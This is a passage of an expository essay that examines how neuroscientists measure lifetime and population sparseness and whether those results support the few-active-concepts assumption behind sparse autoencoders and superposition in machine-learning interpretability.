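# What neural sparseness measurements imply for assuming few active concepts in machine representations

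## Neurons, activations and concepts

Sparse coding represents information through the activity of a few units out of many. The idea comes from neuroscience, where the units are nerve cells. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal workings, have adapted it. They assume that a network's state on any one input combines a few concepts from a very large stock, and they have built tools that search for concepts on that assumption. Their papers often cite brains as a precedent. Whether the precedent is a good one depends on what exactly is sparse in a brain, and on whether it is the same kind of thing that researchers assume is sparse in a machine.

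### Firing rates and activation vectors

Neurons in the brain signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly equal size. Because a spike's size carries so little information, physiologists usually describe a neuron's response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. If a cell in a monkey's visual cortex produces twelve spikes in the 300 milliseconds after the monkey sees a photograph, its response to that photograph is 40 spikes per second. Recording from a hundred cells with electrodes gives a list of a hundred firing rates, called the population response.

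Each unit in an artificial network computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and, in many layers, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is the unit's activation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats as the counterpart of a firing rate. A layer's activation vector is the list of all its units' activations.

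What counts as "one input" depends on the kind of network, and this affects any count of what is active. A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a separate activation vector for each token. Many image models divide an image into square patches and produce a vector for each patch. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) work mostly with single patches, but for some measurements they describe the whole image by taking each item's highest value across all patches. An item that is active on one patch therefore counts as active for the whole image, so the number of active items per image is at least as high as the number for any single patch.

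The analogy between brains and artificial networks has limits. A physiologist samples a tiny part of a brain, whereas researchers can record every neuron of an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. The units also differ. A cell is a physical object that either fired or didn't, but in parts of an artificial network the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. For example, an engineer could rotate all the coordinates of the main channel that carries information between the layers of a transformer (the design behind most language models) and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. The model would behave identically, but different coordinates would be large or small. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" only for layers where something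 in the design, usually a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, singles the coordinates out. A count of active units means little outside those layers.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Some units stand for a single thing, especially in the early layers of image networks, where researchers have found units that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a unit in a well-known image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one unit responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

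A neuron can come to respond to several concepts in more than one way. The simplest case needs only two concepts and two neurons. If the first concept raises both neurons' activations equally, and the second raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, each neuron responds to both concepts. The two activation patterns are still perpendicular, so a later layer can read either concept without interference from the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such a rotation is enough to make neurons polysemantic, so polysemantic neurons are not in themselves evidence of anything more complex.

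A layer might also store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This idea assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that when several concepts are present their directions add up. These assumptions are the core of the linear representation hypothesis. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether the directions add up. They ran a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both through an image model, and found that the first two activation vectors summed to something close to the third. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically clear in the model's activations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples of two objects each are weak evidence for a general law, but they do show what additivity means.

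A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with *n*, and superposition uses these. Because they overlap slightly, reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active direction that overlaps with it. In the smallest case, two concepts share a single dimension, with the first pushing the activation up and the second pushing it down, each by an amount that is never negative. A ReLU recovers a concept's value exactly when only that concept is present, because the sign shows which one it is, but when both are present they partly cancel and the reading is wrong. The scheme therefore works well if the two rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues report that, for this two-concept case, the share of variance that a ReLU reading leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero as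 the concepts become rarer, while a purely linear reading always leaves at least half of it unexplained.

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off by training a tiny network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far the results carry over to real ones. But the logic seems general. Superposition helps when few concepts are present at once, so anyone who explains polysemantic neurons by superposition is already assuming sparse concepts.

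Elhage and colleagues give an informal argument that it is reasonable to assume few concepts are active at once in language. They note that language models contain information about people with a very modest public presence, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. They also give a counterexample from vision. Cells that encode spatial frequency, roughly the fineness of the detail in a patch of the visual field, must be able to represent white noise, which has energy at every frequency at once. A code that relied on frequencies rarely occurring together would fail on this input.

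### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If a layer does hold many concepts in superposition, its activation vector is a sum whose terms an observer cannot see. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to recover the terms. It leaves the original network as it is and trains only on recorded activation vectors. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it approximates each vector *x* as

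*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*) *d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*) *d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ(*x*) *d*ₘ

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are fixed unit-length directions that make up the dictionary, and *b* is a constant offset. The numbers *f*₁(*x*) to *f*ₘ(*x*) change from input to input and make up the code. Each of these numbers is a latent.

To compute the code, the encoder subtracts the offset from the activation vector, takes one weighted sum per latent, adds a constant to each sum and applies a ReLU, which leaves most latents at exactly zero. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its latent and adds the results to the offset. If only latents 17, 802 and 3,001 are nonzero on some token, with values 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the reconstruction is the offset plus 2.0 times direction 17, 0.7 times direction 802 and 0.3 times direction 3,001. The number of nonzero latents on an input is its L0, which is 3 in this invented example.

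The SAE's training objective penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the latents' values. The second penalty favours codes with few active entries. Without it, the problem would have no unique solution, because a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions can reproduce the same vector in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion recorded vectors. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions and studied one of 4,096 most closely. They chose a weak method for finding sparse codes, although more powerful ones exist, because a stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot extract.

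### Three things that can be few

"Few are active" can refer to units, SAE latents or concepts, and the literature often switches between these meanings. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes sparse coding in the visual cortex as a few neurons being active at once, and shortly afterwards describes sparse coding in a language model as a few concepts being active at a given token. Chiaburu and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "features", "concepts", "neurons" and "codes" interchangeably for what an SAE produces, even though they argue that an SAE can meet all the usual formal conditions and still fail to produce concepts that a person would recognise.

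An example that Elhage and colleagues borrow from neuroscience shows how much a count of active neurons can differ from a count of concepts. Take sixteen stimuli, made from four shapes in four colours, and neurons that are either on or off. One code gives every stimulus its own neuron, so a red triangle switches on one neuron out of sixteen. Another has four neurons for shape and four for colour, so a red triangle switches on two out of eight. A third uses four neurons to number the stimuli in binary, and on average two are on. The share of active neurons rises from 6% to 25% to 50% across these codes for the same stimuli, and we can't tell from the neurons whether a red triangle is one concept or two.

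A sparsely active neuron does not necessarily represent a single concept either. Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to get interpretable neurons by training networks in which very few were active, but the neurons remained polysemantic even when only one fired at a time. A simple example shows why. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally likely situations, each of which calls for a different word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network can predict that word perfectly but must divide its probability among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in the first two situations, the network always divides its probability between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. This argument depends on the loss function used to train language models and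 need not hold for others, but it shows that one active neuron does not imply one active concept. The reverse inference also fails, because in the rotated code described above a single concept can activate every neuron.

Latents were meant to close this gap, and to a fair extent they do, because people find them much easier to interpret than neurons. But their number is still partly the researcher's choice. In the 512-entry dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent responded to text in base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In the 4,096-entry dictionary, three did: one mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. They also found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for its use in physics and another for its use in mathematics. A dictionary could instead have one latent for "the" and one for physics,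 so that "the" in a physics text would activate two latents instead of one. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity penalty may push towards the combined latents, because fewer are then active at once, though they suspect that the network itself partly works that way.

Concepts are the hardest of the three to count because nobody has a settled definition of one. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a concept as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last without much confidence. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, instead identifies concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues observe that the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, and that researchers have only estimates of them. Researchers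 can measure the number of active neurons and the L0, but they nearly always have to infer the number of active concepts from something else.

### From Barlow to language models

The idea moved from one of these objects to another as it developed. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems encode natural stimuli economically, a view now called efficient coding. His 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation* restated this as a principle about cells, that the sensory system aims for as complete a representation as possible with the fewest active neurons. In 1996 Olshausen and Field applied the idea to images in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They started from the conjecture that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to describe any natural image. They wrote small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums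 of learned patterns, with a penalty on using many patterns at once. The learned patterns were small oriented edges and stripes, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex prefer. This resemblance is strong evidence that sparseness can explain the shapes those cells respond to, but the experiment didn't measure how many neurons are active, because it involved no neural recordings.

The SAEs of 2023 applied the same mathematics to language model activations. Bricken and colleagues justify their search for sparse codes partly by a "long-standing hypothesis" that the underlying causes of natural data are sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes SAEs as built directly on decades of sparse coding. By then the sparsity claim was about concepts. *Position* gives the intuition that a dataset may span a great many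 concepts while a single sentence or image often contains very few. Klindt and colleagues argue similarly that any one picture shows only a small subset of all possible objects.

The assumption that few concepts are active at once is plausible for objects, but less obviously true of lighting, position, pitch or temperature, which are present in some amount in every scene, sound or weather map. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites a growing body of work in which concepts are active much of the time, or occupy curved surfaces and whole regions of activation space rather than the single directions that SAEs use to represent them. The questions are therefore what brain recordings show about how many neurons respond, and whether assuming few active concepts is fair for images, sounds and quantities that vary continuously. The first question takes more than counting,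 because firing rates are graded and a cell that fires weakly is neither clearly active nor clearly silent.

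## How lifetime and population sparseness are measured

Experimenters usually measure sparseness from a table of firing rates with one row for each neuron and one column for each stimulus. A neuron has high lifetime sparseness if a few entries in its row are large and the rest are close to zero. "Lifetime" here means only the length of the experiment. The neurons' response to a stimulus has high population sparseness if a few entries in that stimulus's column are large and the rest are close to zero.

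Lifetime and population sparseness are easy to confuse because the same formulas apply to both. Lifetime sparseness is also much easier to measure, since it needs only one electrode beside one cell, whereas population sparseness needs recordings from many cells. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, note that earlier studies tended to measure single neurons, and that experimenters and modellers seemed to treat the two measures as interchangeable. They credit Willmore and Tolhurst with pointing out in 2001 that the distinction matters.

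### An index from 0 to 1

One widely used score goes back to Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, define it as the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses:

*a* = (mean *r*)² / mean(*r*²)

For a neuron tested with *n* stimuli, *a* is 1 if the neuron responds equally to all of them and 1/*n* if it responds to only one, so a high value means a dense response. Vinje and Gallant later reversed the scale and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

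*S* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

Both versions are in the literature, and mixing them up leads to wrong conclusions. Rolls and colleagues report an average of 0.68 for face-responsive cells tested with 65 pictures. That would be fairly sparse if it were a value on the reversed scale, but it converts to only about 0.33 on that scale. For a column, the formula is the same, but *n* is the number of neurons.

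The index equals (*n* − *k*) / (*n* − 1), where *k* is the squared sum of the responses divided by the sum of their squares. If three neurons fire equally and the rest are silent, *k* is exactly 3. If the responses are unequal, *k* is an effective number of active neurons, in which weak responses count for less. For example, if four neurons respond to a photograph with 60, 25, 15 and 1 spikes per second, *k* is about 2.3 and the index is 0.57, even though all four are firing.

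Doubling every rate leaves the index unchanged, but adding the same amount to every rate lowers it. The response (1, 0, 0, 0) has an index of 1. If all four neurons also have a baseline rate of 1, the response becomes (2, 1, 1, 1). The squared mean is then 25/16 and the mean square is 7/4, so *a* is 25/28. The index falls to (3/28) / (3/4), or 1/7, even though the stimulus still raises one neuron's rate by 1.

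Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, argue that a good measure should fall when the same amount is added to every value. They treat sparsity as inequality of wealth, and if everyone receives the same huge sum, their existing differences hardly matter. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, also find this behaviour suitable, because some of the arguments for sparse codes concern energy, and energy use depends on the overall firing rate. A researcher interested only in what the stimulus changed might first subtract each neuron's spontaneous rate, and could then get a very different score from the same recording. Subtraction also makes some responses negative. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* uses a variant from Willmore and Tolhurst that handles negative responses by taking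 absolute values.

The index is 0.5 when firing rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and steadily fewer high ones, which gives a rough reference point. The index is undefined for a list of zeros, because the formula divides zero by zero. Berkes and colleagues therefore drop the moments when none of their neurons fired, although these would ordinarily count as the sparsest in the recording.

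### Kurtosis and counts

Lehky and colleagues rely mainly on kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie very far from it:

*K* = mean((*r* − mean *r*)⁴) / (variance of *r*)² − 3

Subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a score of 0. Because the formula uses only deviations from the mean, adding the same baseline to every response doesn't change the score, so (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 1) both score −2/3. But kurtosis has no fixed upper limit. One active neuron out of 4 scores −2/3 and one out of 100 scores about 95, although both responses are as sparse as possible.

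The most intuitive method is to choose a threshold and count the neurons whose responses exceed it. Activity sparseness, one of the measures that Berkes and colleagues use, is the share of neurons whose responses do not exceed the threshold. Researchers set thresholds in different ways. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, counted a neuron as strongly active if its response to an image exceeded half of its own peak response over 2,250 images. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, required firing rate to increase by more than 20 spikes per second. *Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations* uses a threshold of two standard deviations above a neuron's mean rate.

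The choice of threshold affects which neurons count as active as well as how many. Take the four neurons that responded to the photograph with 60, 25, 15 and 1 spikes per second, and suppose their peak rates are 70, 100, 18 and 40. With a threshold of 20 spikes per second, the first and second neurons count as active. With a threshold of half of each neuron's peak rate, the first and third do. With a threshold of zero, all four neurons count as active.

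Different measures of sparseness can be mistakenly compared. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* cites lifetime sparseness values of 0.49 and 0.41 from Tang and colleagues, calls them somewhat lower than its own, and attributes the gap partly to image size. But those figures match the percentages of images, 0.49% and 0.41%, that drove an average neuron in each monkey above half of its peak response. The paper therefore seems to have compared its index with percentages. An index of 0.49 would indicate only moderate sparseness, even though very few images drove these neurons above half of their peak.

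### Four neurons and four stimuli

The table below illustrates the difference between lifetime and population sparseness with three possible codes, each written as a small grid. Each group of four digits is one neuron's row, where 1 means the neuron responded and 0 means it was silent.

| | Each neuron responds to a different stimulus | All neurons respond to stimulus 1 only | Neuron 1 responds to every stimulus |
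|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Lifetime index | 1 for every neuron | 1 for every neuron | 0 for neuron 1, undefined for the others |
| Population index | 1 for every stimulus | 0 for stimulus 1, undefined for the others | 1 for every stimulus |
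| Average share of neurons active | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If each of the four neurons responds to a different stimulus, lifetime and population sparseness are both at their maximum. If all four respond only to stimulus 1, each row still contains a single 1, so every neuron still has a lifetime index of 1. But the column for stimulus 1 is now (1, 1, 1, 1), so its population index is 0. If neuron 1 responds to every stimulus and the others respond to none, each column contains a single 1, so the population index is 1 for every stimulus. But neuron 1 has a lifetime index of 0, and its activity can't be used to tell which stimulus was present.

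The first two codes differ only in where the 1s are within the rows. Reordering a row's entries cannot change that row's lifetime index or kurtosis, but it can move population sparseness from one end of the scale to the other. Lifetime kurtosis alone therefore gives no information about population sparseness.

Simulations have produced something close to the second code. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, trained 256 model neurons on patches of natural photographs, using a rule under which each neuron learned independently. The neurons were individually sparse, but many of them preferred nearly the same pattern, so their responses were highly correlated. Willmore and colleagues remark that population sparseness is "surprisingly poorly correlated" with lifetime sparseness for some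 codes. When the neurons also inhibited one another, they came to prefer a much wider range of patterns.

### When the averages agree

When sparseness is measured by counting active responses, the lifetime and population averages always agree, because both equal the number of active entries in the grid of neurons and images divided by the size of the grid. In one of the monkeys that Tang and colleagues studied, an average image drove 6.0 of 1,225 neurons above half of their peak, and an average neuron exceeded half of its peak on 11 of the 2,250 images. Both averages are 0.49%, or about 13,500 active entries out of about 2.76 million. Tang and colleagues take this match as a sign that lifetime and population sparseness occur together, but it would hold for any set of responses. For the same reason, all three codes in the table have the same average of 25%, although they are very different.

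With the index, average lifetime and population sparseness aren't guaranteed to match. Berkes and colleagues state that the two averages are identical if the units are statistically independent, meaning that one neuron's response doesn't help predict another's. Intuitively, a column is then like a random sample of responses, with the same spread of high and low values as a row. But independence isn't necessary. In the code where each neuron responds to a different stimulus, the averages agree even though one neuron's firing guarantees that the others are silent.

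Independence alone is also not enough, because the neurons must have similar ranges of response. Lehky and colleagues give the example of 99 neurons that fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus and one that fires at 100. These neurons are independent in a trivial sense, since their rates never change, and each has a lifetime index of 0. Yet the population index is about 0.41 and the population kurtosis is about 95. Pseudosparseness, a measure of this sort of misleading score, is high when the same few neurons dominate every response. One remedy is to divide each neuron's responses by its own average before computing population scores. This only rescales each neuron's responses, so lifetime scores stay the same, while the population index in this example drops to 0.

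Rescaling had large effects on real recordings too. Lehky and colleagues recorded from 674 neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while showing them 806 photographs. The median population index was 0.56 on the raw rates but 0.36 after they divided each neuron's responses by its mean, against a median lifetime index of 0.29. When they divided by each neuron's standard deviation instead, population kurtosis fell below lifetime kurtosis. So whether this area is sparser across neurons or across stimuli depends on how one rescales the responses. Berkes and colleagues rescale each unit by the spread or overall size of its responses before they compute the population index.

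Many of these columns also combine separate recordings. Lehky and colleagues recorded from a few cells at a time and then combined their responses to the same photograph, which loses any tendency of neurons to fluctuate together from trial to trial. Their simulations suggest that this loss has little effect on population sparseness. A correlation of 0.05 between neurons, which they consider realistic for their recordings, lowered it by 1.8%, and a correlation of 0.2 lowered it by 6.7%.

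### The same measures for sparse autoencoders

The grid for a sparse autoencoder has a row for each latent and a column for each input, which may be a token or an image patch. L0 is a population measure that counts the nonzero latents in a column. With a threshold of zero, activity sparseness is 1 − L0/N, where N is the number of latents. Firing frequency is a lifetime measure, the share of inputs in a latent's row on which it is nonzero.

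An SAE's mean L0 equals the sum of its latents' firing frequencies, because both equal the total number of nonzero entries divided by the number of inputs. If an SAE has 1,000 latents and a mean L0 of 10, its firing frequencies therefore average 1%. Every latent might fire on 1% of inputs, or 5 latents might fire on every input while the other 995 fire on about 0.5% each. In the second case, half of the latents active on a typical input are the same five every time. The mean L0 is the same in both cases, so you need the individual frequencies to tell whether a dictionary contains dense latents.

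L0 also ignores how strongly a latent is active. Hurley and Rickard object that a count of nonzero entries gives a vanishingly small value the same weight as a large one, and they consider it completely inappropriate for noisy data. A ReLU partly reduces the noise problem because it sets many latents to exactly zero, whereas a measured response may be small but not zero. But weak activations still count in full. For the three latents in the earlier example, with values of 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, L0 is 3, while the effective number *k* from the Treves-Rolls formula is just under 2.

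### What else changes a score

Even with one measure and one set of neurons, the result depends on choices that have little to do with the neural code, such as the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Hromádka and colleagues used a threshold of 20 spikes per second, which they describe as arbitrary, and found that fewer than 5% of neurons in the auditory cortex of awake rats passed it at any moment. Counting every neuron with a statistically significant increase in firing over the same short period roughly doubled the share, to about 10%. Other researchers have used a threshold of 50 spikes per second, which would presumably make the same recordings look even sparser.

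The length of the time window also matters. Hromádka and colleagues counted spikes in 50-millisecond windows, where one extra spike adds 20 spikes per second to the rate. In a half-second window, the same spike would add only 2 spikes per second, far below the threshold. But a longer window can raise the number of responsive neurons if the criterion is any detectable change, because many of these neurons responded only briefly, some during the sound and some after it. Very short windows can make slow-firing neurons appear silent. Lehky and colleagues used 140-millisecond windows and about ten repetitions of each picture, so they could not detect rates below about 0.7 spikes per second. For SAEs, pooling latents over all the patches of an image, as Chiaburu and colleagues sometimes did, works like a longer window.

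Sparseness scores depend on the choice of stimuli too. When Lehky and colleagues duplicated each neuron's responses to 100 of its most effective pictures, mean lifetime kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. Duplicating the responses to 100 of the least effective pictures instead raised it slightly, to 3.65. According to *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, responses in visual cortex become sparser when an image covers more of the visual field, and there is no obvious absolute standard for judging how sparse the cortex is. For SAEs, the stimulus set is the text or images that researchers run through the model. A latent for base64 strings will fire much less often on novels than on computer files.

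Finally, scores tend to rise with sample size. Lehky and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their recordings and found that lifetime kurtosis increased with the number of pictures and population kurtosis with the number of neurons. Small samples often miss the rare, very strong responses that raise kurtosis. The index also depends on sample size. If ten units are equally active and the rest are silent, the population index is 0.91 for 100 units and 0.99 for 1,000. Hurley and Rickard consider this correct, since adding people with no money to a population makes its wealth more concentrated. They also hold that merging a population with an exact copy of itself should not change the score. The rescaled index fails this test, since it is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) but 6/7 for two copies of that list joined together.

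Adding units to an artificial network can change how each unit responds. Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, trained networks to encode an image of a handwritten digit as a list of spike counts and then reconstruct the image from it. The training objective penalises firing, much as an SAE's objective penalises active latents. They report that sparseness increased as the number of spiking units rose from 2 to 2,048, measured both by a count above a threshold and by the Treves-Rolls index. The index is the clearer evidence, because the formula they print for the count gives the share of units above the threshold, which should fall as a code becomes sparser. They computed the index for each unit over the images, which makes it a lifetime measure, so a longer list of units cannot by itself explain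 the increase. Each unit became more selective, presumably because it had less of the image to encode. The digits were the same throughout, so the rise in sparseness reflects the size of the code and not a change in how many things the images contained.

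## Why a code might use few active units

Spikes use energy, so brains face a penalty on firing, as does the digit-encoding network of Johnson and colleagues. Neuroscientists have also based arguments for sparse codes on the needs of memory, the redundancy of sensory input and the structure of the natural world. These arguments have different premises, so some may hold for a trained network even if others don't.

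### The price of a spike

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how many neurons the human cortex has enough energy to keep active. A spike moves ions across the cell's membrane and triggers the release of neurotransmitter, and reversing these changes takes energy. Lennie estimated that each spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's main fuel. Other functions, such as maintaining cells and their resting voltage, leave only about 13% of the cortex's energy for spikes. Spread over 19 billion neurons, this is enough for 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, only 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, and only if all the others are silent. When Lennie chose every uncertain quantity to make spikes use less energy, the sustainable rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about 1 neuron in 53.

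Spikes use less energy in rodents, and Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, predicted that at most 15% of rodent neurons would be active at once. They assumed that four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters a cell during a spike, a figure from the squid giant axon. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the factor of four with 1.24, from mammalian cortical neurons, which lowered the spikes' share of signalling energy from 47% to 21%. Lennie's estimate also relied on the older figure. Correcting it would raise the firing rate that the energy supply can sustain by about 40%, but that would still allow fewer than 1% of human cortical neurons to be strongly active.

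A limit on supply does not by itself determine the best number of active neurons. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, weighed what a code can represent against what it costs to run. In the simplest case, neurons are independent, and each is on with probability *p* and otherwise off. The most information that each can carry, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

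A neuron that is active with probability *p* and otherwise silent carries the most information, 1 bit, when *p* is ½. But if an active neuron uses *r* times as much energy as a silent one, the code carries the most information per unit of energy when *p* = (1 − *p*)^*r*. The best *p* is then ½ for *r* = 1, about 16% for *r* = 10 and about 3% for *r* = 100. In the last case, each neuron carries only about a fifth of a bit, but the population carries about two and a half times as much information per unit of energy as it would with half its neurons active.

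*Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) estimates that real brains are most efficient when 1% to 16% of their neurons are active. If neurons instead took a lot of energy to maintain and signals took little, it would be better, according to the paper, to have few neurons and use them all.

A transformer is close to that opposite case. Artificial networks usually carry out every multiplication, needed or not, whereas brains produce spikes only when needed (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*). Multiplying by zero then uses as much energy as multiplying by any other number, so *r* is about 1. Exceptions include chips that skip zeros and mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their sub-networks on each token. But the training objective of a standard transformer has no term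 for energy, and such a term can matter. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, explain that a model neuron optimised only for information uses all its response levels equally often, while a penalty on energy use favours low firing rates. The effect can be small, since firing rates in their simulated networks were only slightly higher without the penalty. Either way, the energy argument gives no reason to expect sparse activations in a standard transformer.

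### Room for memories

A second argument comes from associative memory, in which part of a stored pattern brings back the rest. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) traces it to a network that Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins proposed in 1969. It stores patterns of ones and zeros by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. In 1980 Palm showed that such a network can reliably retrieve the most patterns when the number of active units grows roughly as log₂ *n*, where *n* is the total number of units. That is about 10 active units out of 1,000, or 20 out of a million.

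A code might use few active units to reduce interference between stored patterns. Suppose 1,000 units have a million possible connections, all off at first, and storing a pattern turns on every connection among its active units. A pattern with 10 active units turns on 100 connections, but one with 500 turns on 250,000. Three unrelated patterns of 500 active units turn on more than half of all connections, so a cue for one pattern also excites many units that belong to the others.

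This argument depends on how the network learns, though not on biology. Willshaw's rule only strengthens connections. Gradient descent, which trains transformers, moves each weight up or down to reduce the prediction error, so it can correct some of the interference that overlapping patterns cause. A transformer layer also does more than recall stored patterns. Interference is still a problem for any network that stores a lot in shared weights, but Palm's optimum need not apply to a transformer's activations.

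### Removing redundancy

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and much of what the eye sends to the brain is therefore predictable from the rest. In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave argued that perception uses such regularities. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that each relay in a sensory pathway recodes its input to reduce redundancy while losing little information. This was the original form of efficient coding. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, warn against confusing this kind of efficiency with saving energy.

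Redundancy, in this sense, is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. For nerve fibres that either carry an impulse or don't, capacity depends on the number of fibres and their average firing rate. A hundred independent fibres, each active half the time, can carry 100 bits in one time step with about 50 impulses. Just over 500 fibres, each active 3% of the time, can carry the same 100 bits with about 15 impulses. Neither code has any redundancy, so which is better depends on whether fibres or impulses are scarce. Barlow allowed for a limit on impulses, but as a separate assumption, so the case for a sparse code again rests on the need to limit firing.

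Forty years later, Barlow (2001) went further in *Redundancy reduction revisited* and concluded that codes which reduce redundancy would typically be dense, with many neurons active at once. The brain also doesn't seem to compress its input this way. The two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, but the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so capacity probably rises along the pathway. Redundancy must then rise too, because the cortex cannot add information about the image.

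Barlow also argued that a compressed code would be bad for learning, because an animal needs to know how often things happen. Ten on-off units can distinguish about 1,000 inputs, but each unit is then active for hundreds of them, so the brain can't tell from any one unit's activity how often a particular input occurred. In a simple model by Gardner-Medwin and Barlow, reliable counting requires about as many units as there are inputs. The inputs that the brain needs to distinguish must share few active units. Barlow therefore stopped claiming that brains mainly remove redundancy, though he still thought they must discover it.

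In a transformer, reducing redundancy does not favour sparse codes over dense ones, and may favour dense ones. A layer has a fixed number of units, as in the case where fibres are scarce, and a code that used the layer's full capacity would make every unit active often.

### Few causes at a time

A code may also use few active units because of the structure of its input. If each natural image results from a few causes out of many possible ones, a code whose units match those causes will be sparse without any pressure to save energy. David Field developed this idea in 1987 and 1994. *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* (Daniel Graham, July 2026) describes Field's example of two sets of points on a plane, one forming an oval cloud and the other lying along two lines that cross at an angle. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation,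 gives the same two axes for both sets, and most points have a moderate value on each axis. But if the axes follow the two crossing lines, every point in the second set has one large value and one near zero. No choice of axes does this for the oval cloud. Graham stresses that no code is sparse for every possible input.

Field's 1994 simulations showed that filters like those of cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond sparsely to natural scenes. Olshausen and Field then reversed the procedure, asking for a sparse code and letting the filters emerge. Their objective, which learning minimises, has two parts:

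*E* = (squared error between the patch and *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + …) + *λ* [*S*(*a*₁/*σ*) + *S*(*a*₂/*σ*) + …]

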